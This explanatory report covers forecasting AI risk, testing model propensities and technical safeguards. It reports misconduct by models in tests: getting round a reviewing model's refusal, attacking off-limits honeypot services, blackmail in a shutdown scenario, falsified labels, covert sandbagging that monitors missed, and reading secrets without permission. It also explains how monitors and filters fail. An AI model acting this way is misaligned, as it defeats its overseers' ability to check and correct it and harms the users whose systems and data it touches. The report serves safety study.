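Companies typically test a model with hundreds or thousands of prompts, but their products handle billions a day. A model that refuses a dangerous request in 1,000 tests may therefore still comply after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to estimate the failures that a small test misses in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025).

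Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. Given the same prompt over and over, it may refuse almost every time but comply once in 100,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. A test that records one refusal per prompt cannot distinguish a prompt that never works from one that occasionally does. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Collect a sample of the prompts that users are likely to send, and estimate p for each one.
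2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts the product will handle, and convert the result back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have a p of at least 10^−6, or one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have a p of at least 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. Under this method, it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, to about −2.7 at 10,000 prompts and −1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore work in about 1.7% of attempts, compared with about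 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

Rare harmful answers can also become likely when enough people send prompts. If 100,000 people each send a prompt with a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance that at least one of them gets one is 1 − (1 − 10^−5)^100,000, or about 63%.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small samples and compared them with the larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% did. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler one that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it 72% of the time. Underestimates are the worse error because they make a model look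 safer than it is.

These probabilities can range from one in a billion to near certainty, so an estimate within a factor of ten is still useful. A developer who learns that a prompt will probably work in about 1% of attempts knows to fix the model before release.

The method also forecast a model's own behavior fairly well. Jones and colleagues gave a model up to 100,000 sets of background instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option would, for example, increase its power or help it avoid shutdown. Their forecasts of how likely the model was to choose that option in the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. However, a model's multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to what it does when free to act.

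The method's main weakness is its assumption that the test prompts come from the same mix as the real ones. Attackers change their prompts when the first ones fail, and users find new uses for a product. Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, far less than the step from a laboratory test to a popular product. Most of their misuse tests measured the chance of the model producing one particular sentence or keyword, because sampling thousands of full answers takes much more computation.

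The forecast is a number of prompts, which a company has to convert into time. If the first failure is expected at about 10 million prompts and people send a million relevant ones a day, the company has about ten days to act. Developers could repeat the calculation on real traffic after release, as Jones and colleagues suggest, which would partly address the problem of changing prompts.

### Polling experts and forecasters

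Some questions, such as when criminals will use AI to make a pathogen or when a government will step in, cannot be answered by extending a trend or drawing a sample. The only option is to ask people. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). The panellists receive a precisely worded question with a deadline, and they give probabilities and explain their reasons.

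The experts' forecasts spread widely around the panel's median. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of this spread came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Adding more experts would make the average more precise, but it would not reduce their disagreement or their individual uncertainty.

A question's wording can also distort the results. One LEAP question asked panellists to predict how the panel would later judge events, rather than what would happen. The institute had to revise its report after a reader pointed out that it had presented the answers as ordinary forecasts.

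In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey defined AGI roughly as an AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical job. A company's threshold may lie well below that level, so these dates give little indication of when a model will become dangerous.

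### How past forecasts turned out

Many forecasts have underestimated how fast AI ability would grow. METR's original study projected a horizon of 167 hours between late 2028 and early 2031, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). Every row of the table above gives an earlier date, even at the original seven-month doubling time, because models were so far ahead of the old trend by 2026.

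AISI's cyber forecasts had a similar problem. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. For a threshold three doublings away, this revision alone reduces the forecast time from 24 months to about 14. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

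AISI found that the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. This check tests whether one past result is distorting the trend, but it can't predict whether the trend will change. AISI does not yet know whether the two models are a one-off jump or the start of a faster pace.

Panels have also missed large advances. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, among other questions, how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal performance by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems reached that level in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since about one in twelve events with an 8.6% chance should happen. But the institute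 later concluded, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasts have also been too fast. The best-known fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. When the project graded the scenario, it found that events were moving more slowly than predicted. Naam is more critical, arguing that the scenario greatly overestimates the length of the real research tasks AI can complete, and that the gap between the scenario and reality is growing. But the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the speed of AI research at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Whether *AI 2027* was too fast therefore depends partly on which of its predictions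 one checks.

Naam's objection is serious because a trend that holds only on tidy tasks would be a poor guide to real-world danger. He points out that, at an 80% success rate, the length of the tasks AI completes inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. But the company's figures also show fast progress at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded at 23% of research tasks of two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half that length in March, which suggests that the task length they could manage at a given, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. These tasks are much shorter than METR's horizon, but the length agents can manage also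 appears to be growing rapidly.

*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The reasoning is plausible, because a company can multiply its spending on one kind of training only while that spending is small. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November shows no slowdown so far, but one could still come in 2027.

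### Why harm may not follow the same curve

Even a perfect forecast of test scores would not give the date at which harm begins, partly because many harms require several steps to all succeed. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, like the one on AISI's simulated company network, and a model gets each step right independently and with the same probability. It would complete 3% of attacks at 90% per step, 19% at 95%, and 72% at 99%. A nine-point rise in the success rate per step would therefore take the model from rarely completing the attack to usually completing it.

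Real models can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others, so the actual curve will differ. An attack may also stay impossible until a model can do one particular step. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run its models for users. The average of the two rates would be a poor predictor of success on a project that needs both skills.

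Harm also depends on factors unrelated to the scores. A capability can spread suddenly when a company releases a model, or when an open-weight model catches up with a restricted one. Defenses improve too, and AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in using recent models to find software weaknesses. Harm could therefore stay flat or even fall while scores rise, or jump while scores barely move.

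### Using a forecast with a wide range

Some critics dismiss such forecasts because of these problems. Witkin thinks we can learn little from METR's trend about whether AI threatens human survival or how it will affect jobs. He is right that predicting when AI will reach a test score is not the same as predicting when it will cause a catastrophe or mass unemployment. One of METR's researchers also wrote in January 2026 that many people overstate the precision of the measurements, though METR (2026) still stands by the core results. But a safety team often only needs to decide whether to start work now, and a wide range of dates can be enough for that.

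A forecast can be precise enough for planning a safeguard without giving the date to within a month. Suppose a particular safeguard becomes necessary at a 167-hour horizon, which is reached in 195 to 525 days in the earlier example. If the safeguard takes 240 days to build and check, the team should start at once, because waiting for a better estimate could leave the model unprotected. If it takes 60 days, the team can wait two months, measure again and still have time. If it takes 600 days, even the latest date is too soon, and the company has to find a quicker safeguard or delay the model.

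Costs matter as well as timing. Starting early makes sense when

p · L > C

where p is the chance that the threshold arrives before a later start would have produced a safeguard, L is the loss that an early start would prevent in that case, and C is the extra cost of starting early. If the loss is 50 times the cost, an early start pays off whenever p is above 2%. Forecasters who disagree about whether p is 10% or 60% should still agree on what to do.

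The same reasoning gives much weaker support for expensive steps that are hard to reverse. A government that wanted to close a data centre or ban a type of model on a set date would need a far better forecast than anyone can now provide. Bengio and colleagues think progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi sensibly argues that a plan is bad if it fails when the crucial events come in 2027 or has no fallback if they come later.

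### Making forecasts better

Forecasters could start by registering their predictions, which means publishing, before the result is known, a specific number and a way to check it. Todd did something close to this in spring 2026, when he estimated that Mythos would have a horizon of about 40 hours at a 50% success rate and about 6 hours at 80%. He named the 80% figure as a key one to watch, which was a good choice because METR's longest task was 30 hours and its tests could not have confirmed a 40-hour horizon. A public list of such predictions would show which methods work, whereas without one people tend to remember the forecasts that came true.

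Tests that developers have never seen would help too. When METR left out the tasks whose solutions were public, most models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to about 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks. METR suspects the model is good at the kind of optimisation problem that a few of those tasks contain, which is plausible but hard to confirm. With a larger set of private tasks, the result would depend less on a few problems, and nobody would have to rely on the company's word about its training data.

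Forecasters can also hold back some of their own data to test a method. METR compared several ways of fitting its success curve by hiding one group of similar tasks at a time and predicting the results on those tasks. A simple version that used the same slope for every model did best. To test a doubling time in the same way, forecasters could fit the trend to models released before a certain date, predict the results of later models, and count how often the actual results fell inside the stated range.

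Sharing results between companies might improve forecasts the most, because outsiders usually see only released models. In November 2026, METR published an investigation of Anthropic that included unreleased models. It found that the company's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* According to thezvi, a forecaster with only the public models could still have argued that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

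OpenAI argues that companies should have to track and publicly report signs that AI is speeding up its own development. Even a modest version of this would help forecasters. Each company would run the same private tests whenever it finished training a major model, and report the score and date to a body that all the companies trusted. Three of the unreleased models in METR's investigation finished training between July and October, so forecasters could have had their scores weeks or months before the report came out.

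## Judging how a model will behave when it is not being tested

Forecasts of a model's capabilities do not predict how it will use them. An agent that can break into networks is dangerous if a criminal directs it, and also if it breaks into networks without being asked. To estimate the chance of unprompted misconduct, scientists have to study the model's propensities (what it tends to do) as well as its capabilities.

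### Why propensity is harder to predict than capability

One genuine success proves that a model has a capability, but its propensity is how often it behaves in a certain way, which varies with the situation. A model may leave a locked file alone a thousand times and then find a way round the lock after failing at a task for hours. Pushing the model to perform, as testers do in a capability evaluation, would change the behaviour they want to measure, so they have to guess which situations it will meet after release and recreate them convincingly.

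Small changes in a model's instructions can change how it behaves in a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises where earlier attempts had failed, and made it look as though someone had left internet access on by accident. The model attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. A forecast for real use would therefore have to take into account how carefully customers write their instructions.

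Scientists have three main sources of evidence about how a model tends to behave. They can watch what it does in realistic tests, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts), or examine its internal activity, as interpretability researchers do.

### Tests that resemble real work

OpenAI built several of its tests after Astra had finished training, so the model could not have been trained on them. In one, a second AI model that reviews risky commands has just refused a request. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In a similar test, the obstacle is a software warning, such as an error message denying access. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

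Other tests use a honeypot, a tempting opportunity that the model is supposed to leave alone. OpenAI designed one after its agents broke into systems at the company Hugging Face during a hacking evaluation in July 2026. The test gave models extremely hard problems of the same kind and planted an answer in a nearby service that was off limits. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the service in 55.4% of runs. Astra left it alone in every run and solved the real problem in 1.3% of them. OpenAI warns that Astra's result is limited evidence of restraint, because the test covers only two planted services in one unusual kind of exercise.

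A test that finds no misbehavior also has a margin of error. If a model misbehaves in none of n independent runs, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. Apollo Research had Astra label data for a simulated study of AI welfare. When the prompt explained what harm false labels would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, so its true rate in that setting is probably below 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. More runs can narrow these limits, but they don't measure how a model behaves in situations the testers never thought of.

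Testers can replay real situations instead of inventing them. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents, cut each conversation off before the agent's last turn, and had Astra and Sol each redo that turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses. A monitor then rated misconduct from 0 to 4, where level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at level 3, and flagged neither at level 4.

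If the two models were equally prone to misconduct, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand, so the improvement is probably real. Even so, the absolute rate is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, and a product that handled a million such tasks a day would produce about 630 of them. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages. The tasks came from OpenAI's own offices, and the company treats the result mainly as evidence about internal use.

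### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Testers usually measure it by counting how often the model's chain of thought mentions a possible test.

| Setting | GPT-6 Astra | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed coding tasks at OpenAI | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
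| Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% | None reported |

Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the model often recognised that it was being tested. For these reasons, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a shorter summary released the same day, reports that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol, but does not report how often Astra recognised tests.

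The replayed tasks probably gave the model fewer clues that it was being tested, because they started from real conversations, but they were still imperfect copies. When a judge model had to pick the real version from a pair, it chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart.

A model may behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. For example, it may attack a hospital network more readily if it believes the network is fake. AISI found that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, but does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the 12% rate overstates the real danger. However, AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they overstepped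 their instructions. A model that makes this mistake could do real damage.

A model can also mention a test without acting on the thought. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how people will grade or monitor it and then acts on that reasoning in a way that makes the test result misleading. Another AI model looks for such cases in the chain of thought, but it can only interpret what the first model wrote, not establish what caused the behaviour.

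OpenAI also excluded every replayed task in which either model showed signs of awareness that it was being tested. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol on the remaining tasks. This is decent evidence that test awareness does not explain the whole improvement, but it does not account for any awareness that the models did not put into words.

### Reading the chain of thought

A chain of thought can reveal things that a model's actions do not. When a model fails a task, for example, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. Monitorability is the extent to which a monitor, usually another AI model, can detect things like deliberate failure.

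To measure how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour, OpenAI needs cases where it already knows the answer. It might add a hint to a question, check that the hint changes the model's answers, and then test whether the monitor can detect the hint's effect. OpenAI gives the monitor the chain of thought, the actions, or both. The monitor's score depends on how often it detects the behaviour being tested for and how often it correctly clears innocent behaviour.

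Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. When Astra wrote more, most, but not all, of the gap closed. On one set of health questions, information that OpenAI had added shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave unrelated reasons.

Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol. Forkast, a news site, describes a turn towards this kind of monitoring. But in one exercise both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitors did better on Astra only because it hid them more clumsily, so the improvement is less encouraging than it looks.

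A chain of thought is also less trustworthy if the model can control how it is written. Testers check this by giving the model arbitrary instructions, such as to reason entirely in lower-case letters. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggle to follow such instructions. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics with no written reasoning. Its 50% time horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the figure, but a gap of this size suggests that much more of the model's reasoning can now happen without being written down.

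The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal this. A monitor reading the chain of thought missed about nine cases in ten, although the same monitor caught Sol nearly every time. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly. This is also a problem for capability evaluations, because a reassuringly low score might be deliberate.

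These tests show what Astra can do under instruction, and OpenAI's other results suggest it breaks rules less often than Sol. Concealment failed completely in one case, where OpenAI asked Astra to solve hard mathematics problems secretly while programming, and a monitor with access to everything detected this every time. Astra apparently cannot disguise reasoning it needs to write down. For now, undetected misconduct is probably limited to acts that take little written reasoning, but this limit will loosen as models learn to do more without writing.

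OpenAI is still looking for the cause of Astra's greater control. It is fairly confident it did not put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought in training, and quite confident changes to the model's architecture did not cause it. Forkast reports that Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, has warned that scaling up "opaque recurrence", in which a model repeats computations internally without writing anything, could destroy monitorability. OpenAI says it will not accept a decline in monitorability beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models behave well in unfamiliar situations, but it gives no figure for that limit.

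### Examining a model's internal activity

OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) describe one, the "Jacobian lens", in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It finds words that a model is ready to output but has not output.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, a long list of numbers, h, holds what the model has computed so far at a given point in the text. The method works as follows:

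1. Measure how small changes to h alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and at later ones.
2. Average these effects over many positions and 1,000 prompts. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer.
3. To read the model's activity at some moment, calculate softmax(W · norm(Jh)). Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for converting its final layer into words, and softmax turns the results into a score for every word in its vocabulary.

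The highest-scoring words show what the model is disposed to talk about. Averaging matters because it removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt.

Researchers can check whether these words play a part in the model's reasoning by swapping one for another. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered "8" without writing "spider", but the word appeared in the lens. When they replaced the activity for "spider" with that for "ant", Claude answered "6".

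Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to find out how much a model's good conduct depended on recognising a test. In their scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then suppressed the activity linked to 28 such words and word fragments. The share of runs in which the model described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs.

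Zero cases of blackmail in 180 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, by the 3/n rule. The rate rose to 7% after the model's awareness of being tested was suppressed, so recognising the test had probably been holding back some misconduct. But the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of runs, so its good conduct did not depend entirely on recognising the test. The 7% rate is not a forecast for real use, because the scenario was designed to tempt the model, and the model had lost access to concepts such as "simulation" and "experiment" that it may need for sound reasoning.

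The lens can also raise false alarms. "Leverage" and a fragment of "blackmail" appeared while the unaltered model read the emails, though it never attempted blackmail in those 180 runs. A model may represent a harmful option because it has noticed it, is considering it or is about to reject it, and researchers cannot tell which from the words alone.

The lens can also miss things. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's internal activity, Claude named the wrong language for a passage but continued it in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the activity that the lens reads, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that well-practised misconduct might do the same. It is also limited to concepts that match a single token.

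Results from models with known faults are more encouraging. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model whose training by other researchers had taught it to cheat on programming tasks. On 40 ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fraud" and "secretly" at the start of the model's answers, but almost never showed them for a normal model. This suggests that the lens could work as a screening tool. However, Gurnee and colleagues knew which kind of fault to look for, and a company checking a new model would not.

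### METR's reviews of Anthropic's argument

Before relying on a model, a company has to combine all this evidence into a judgement. Anthropic does this in its sabotage risk reports, which resemble safety cases. In them, it assesses whether a model might act on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research or corrupting the training data of future models. METR has reviewed two of these reports, with access to unpublished material.

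The 2025 report, on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, made three general claims about Opus 4. The model was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted the claim about unreliability, mostly accepted the other two, and agreed that the risk was very low. Its main doubt was that a model might learn in training to do some simple reasoning, such as recognising a test or deciding to keep quiet about a bad intention, without writing it down. The claim about complex tasks would not rule this out, and Anthropic's tests might not detect it.

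The review also led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought, but when METR asked for details, the company checked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. Such pressure matters because a model that is penalized for revealing bad intentions may learn to conceal them instead of dropping them.

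In 2026, Anthropic made a similar case for Claude Opus 4.6. It argued that the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous goals, that the company's tests had found none, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them. It added that the model's limited ability to reason in secret and carry out long plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under the company's monitoring. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 was really unable to hide dangerous goals.

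METR had two main objections. First, Anthropic relied heavily on artificial scenarios without studying in depth how evaluation awareness affected the results, and METR knew of minor misconduct that the company's assessment had missed. Second, Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees. METR added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

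Both reviews reached a reassuring conclusion, but the grounds for it had weakened. In 2025, METR could worry less about evaluation awareness because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. That argument gets harder to make as models become more capable, so reviewers have to rely more on evidence that a model would not misbehave even if it could.

### Whether good conduct in tests is still evidence

Apollo thinks Astra's good conduct in its tests provides little evidence about the model's alignment. OpenAI thinks that improvement across many tests, including unfamiliar ones, is some evidence that the model will behave well elsewhere. The strength of such evidence depends largely on how an unsafe model would behave during a test.

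Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in half of the tests it does not recognise and in none of those it does, while a safe model always behaves well. Before testing a model, scientists think there is a 10% chance it is unsafe. If the model never recognises a test, passing ten tests lowers that chance to about 0.01%. If it has a 50% chance of recognising each test, passing ten lowers the chance that it is unsafe to about 0.6%. If it recognises every test, the chance stays at 10% however many it passes.

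The middle figure is probably too optimistic, because a model that recognises one artificial scenario is likely to recognise others like it. Tests are still good evidence about carelessness and overeagerness, which OpenAI finds cause most misconduct in coding. They are much weaker evidence about a model that behaves well in order to pass, and such a model could do the most harm.

More realistic tests would help, and replaying real tasks seems the best approach so far. But testers can replay only what people have already asked models to do. Those records may contain no opportunity for a model to disable its own monitoring unnoticed, so testers would have to write an artificial scenario to see whether it would.

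Data from real use avoids the problem of artificial scenarios. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use, both inside the company and among customers. But this evidence arrives after release and includes only the misconduct that monitors catch. A few weeks without detected incidents are also weak evidence about an act that a model might attempt once a year. METR recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into recording incidents and share the records with reviewers, since a report of no incidents is reliable only if the search was thorough.

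Checks on a model's internal activity can address cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. A company could run each important test twice, once normally and once with the internal activity linked to testing suppressed, and publish how often the tested behavior occurred in each run. A large difference would be a clear warning not to rely on the normal result, but a small one would be reassuring only if the suppression had worked. So far, the main sign that it has worked is that the model stops mentioning the test.

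## Keeping a known risk under technical control

Tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave well, so scientists also have to limit the damage it can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company changes its mix of safeguards over a model's life. During training, when staff know least about a model's behaviour, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring. After release, the model needs access to files and websites to be useful, so the company relies more on the model behaving well and on controls in the product.

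### Training a model to refuse

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, such as one for code to break into a hospital's network. This stops casual misuse and adds little to the cost of running the model. But attackers write jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse. Testers therefore measure how well refusal training works by collecting jailbreaks and counting how many the model resists. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

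The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is still high enough to matter if an attacker keeps trying. If ten jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one version of a trick will often resist similar ones, which helps the defender, but a skilled attacker also learns from each failure.

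The test covers only jailbreaks somebody has already thought of. To find new ones, companies need red-teamers, people who attack their own employer's systems to look for weaknesses. Some red-teamers must know the dangerous field well. A question about a software flaw may come from someone who wants to exploit it or someone who has to repair it, and a security specialist is needed to decide where the model should start refusing. OpenAI also reruns the jailbreaks it found in earlier rounds to check that a new model still resists them.

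### Filtering requests and answers

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks what users ask and what the model answers. It can block an answer when the model fails to refuse, and developers can update it without retraining the model. Some of OpenAI's filters look for signs of cyber abuse in the model's internal activity rather than in its words. The company has also worked on tracking users' activity across conversations, which matters because an attacker can split one dangerous project into several harmless-looking questions.

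A filter's strength depends on how many harmful requests it misses and how many legitimate ones it blocks. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate ones. If 100 in every million requests are harmful, it will catch 99 of them and also flag 9,999 legitimate ones. About 99% of its alarms will be false, so a company that blocks every flagged request will block mostly legitimate ones. If the company wants people to check the alarms first, it needs either many reviewers or a second automated check.

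OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run. It warned users that the system might interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to hacking. To reduce these interruptions, analysts need to track both legitimate work that is blocked and misuse that is missed. Specialists also need to be available at any hour to deal with new attacks, and OpenAI has a 24-hour programme for investigating newly discovered jailbreaks.

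A filter adds the most protection when it fails for different reasons than the model does. Suppose 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past the model and the filter misses 10% of attempts. If the two fail independently, 0.85% of attempts get past both, but if every attempt that beats the model also beats the filter, 8.5% still get through. Testing the model and the filter separately cannot distinguish these cases, so red-teamers also have to attack the whole system.

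### Restricting Astra's cyber functions

A company can also limit a dangerous function to people it trusts, as OpenAI did with Astra. The case shows how a threshold can trigger a safeguard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before release for models at the "High" level, and also during development for models at the "Critical" level.

A model can reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human help. Or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level.

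Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers may have been in its training data. So OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than Sol on these, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it developed working attacks on a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

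The public would get a version of Astra with tight limits on advanced cyber work. Only a small group of testers would have the most advanced functions at first (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), the group includes the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name those organisations. OpenAI planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

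OpenAI shortened its response time by preparing early. It began to tighten its controls in August, when it could not yet rule out the Critical level. If it had waited until 1 September, it would have lost more than three weeks of work on the safeguards. It could also build on protections it had used since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity.

The restriction keeps a capability that has succeeded in tests away from most of the people who might misuse it. To measure how well the restriction works, a company would have to count the unsuitable people who get access and the legitimate defenders who don't. It needs staff who can verify applicants' identities and understand their work. The staff also have to watch approved accounts, because a thief with a stolen login gets the same access as its owner. There is commercial pressure to approve more customers, because OpenAI,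 according to Fortune, regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

The protection is also temporary. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. The restriction is therefore most useful if defenders use the time to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

### Monitoring a model at work

Refusals and filters deal mainly with dangerous requests, but monitoring can also catch a model that does something dangerous during an innocent task. In OpenAI's system, as described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions, any reasoning it wrote and the order of events. If they find a serious problem, the system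 alerts a person.

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. In the most serious cases, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the model. The process could take an hour, which is short for a human investigation but long for an agent that runs commands continuously.

The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it watches. It also takes a lot of people. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. OpenAI sends its most serious alerts to safety, security and research staff. Keeping one person from each group on duty at all times would take about 13 people. A company can reduce that number by having people on call at home, but they will respond more slowly.

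The most important measure of a monitor is its recall, the share of real misconduct that it catches. Recall is hard to measure in ordinary use because nobody knows how much misconduct the monitor missed. Testers can plant examples or replay old incidents, but how well the result predicts future recall depends on how closely these tests resemble future incidents. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on the chain of thought, which reveals less in Astra than in Sol.

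### Isolating test systems

A sandbox is an isolated computer environment in which a model can run programs without affecting anything outside. It protects other systems even when the model refuses nothing and no monitor notices its actions. But most useful tasks require something from outside, such as a software package or a web page, and any connection that supplies it could also let the model affect other systems.

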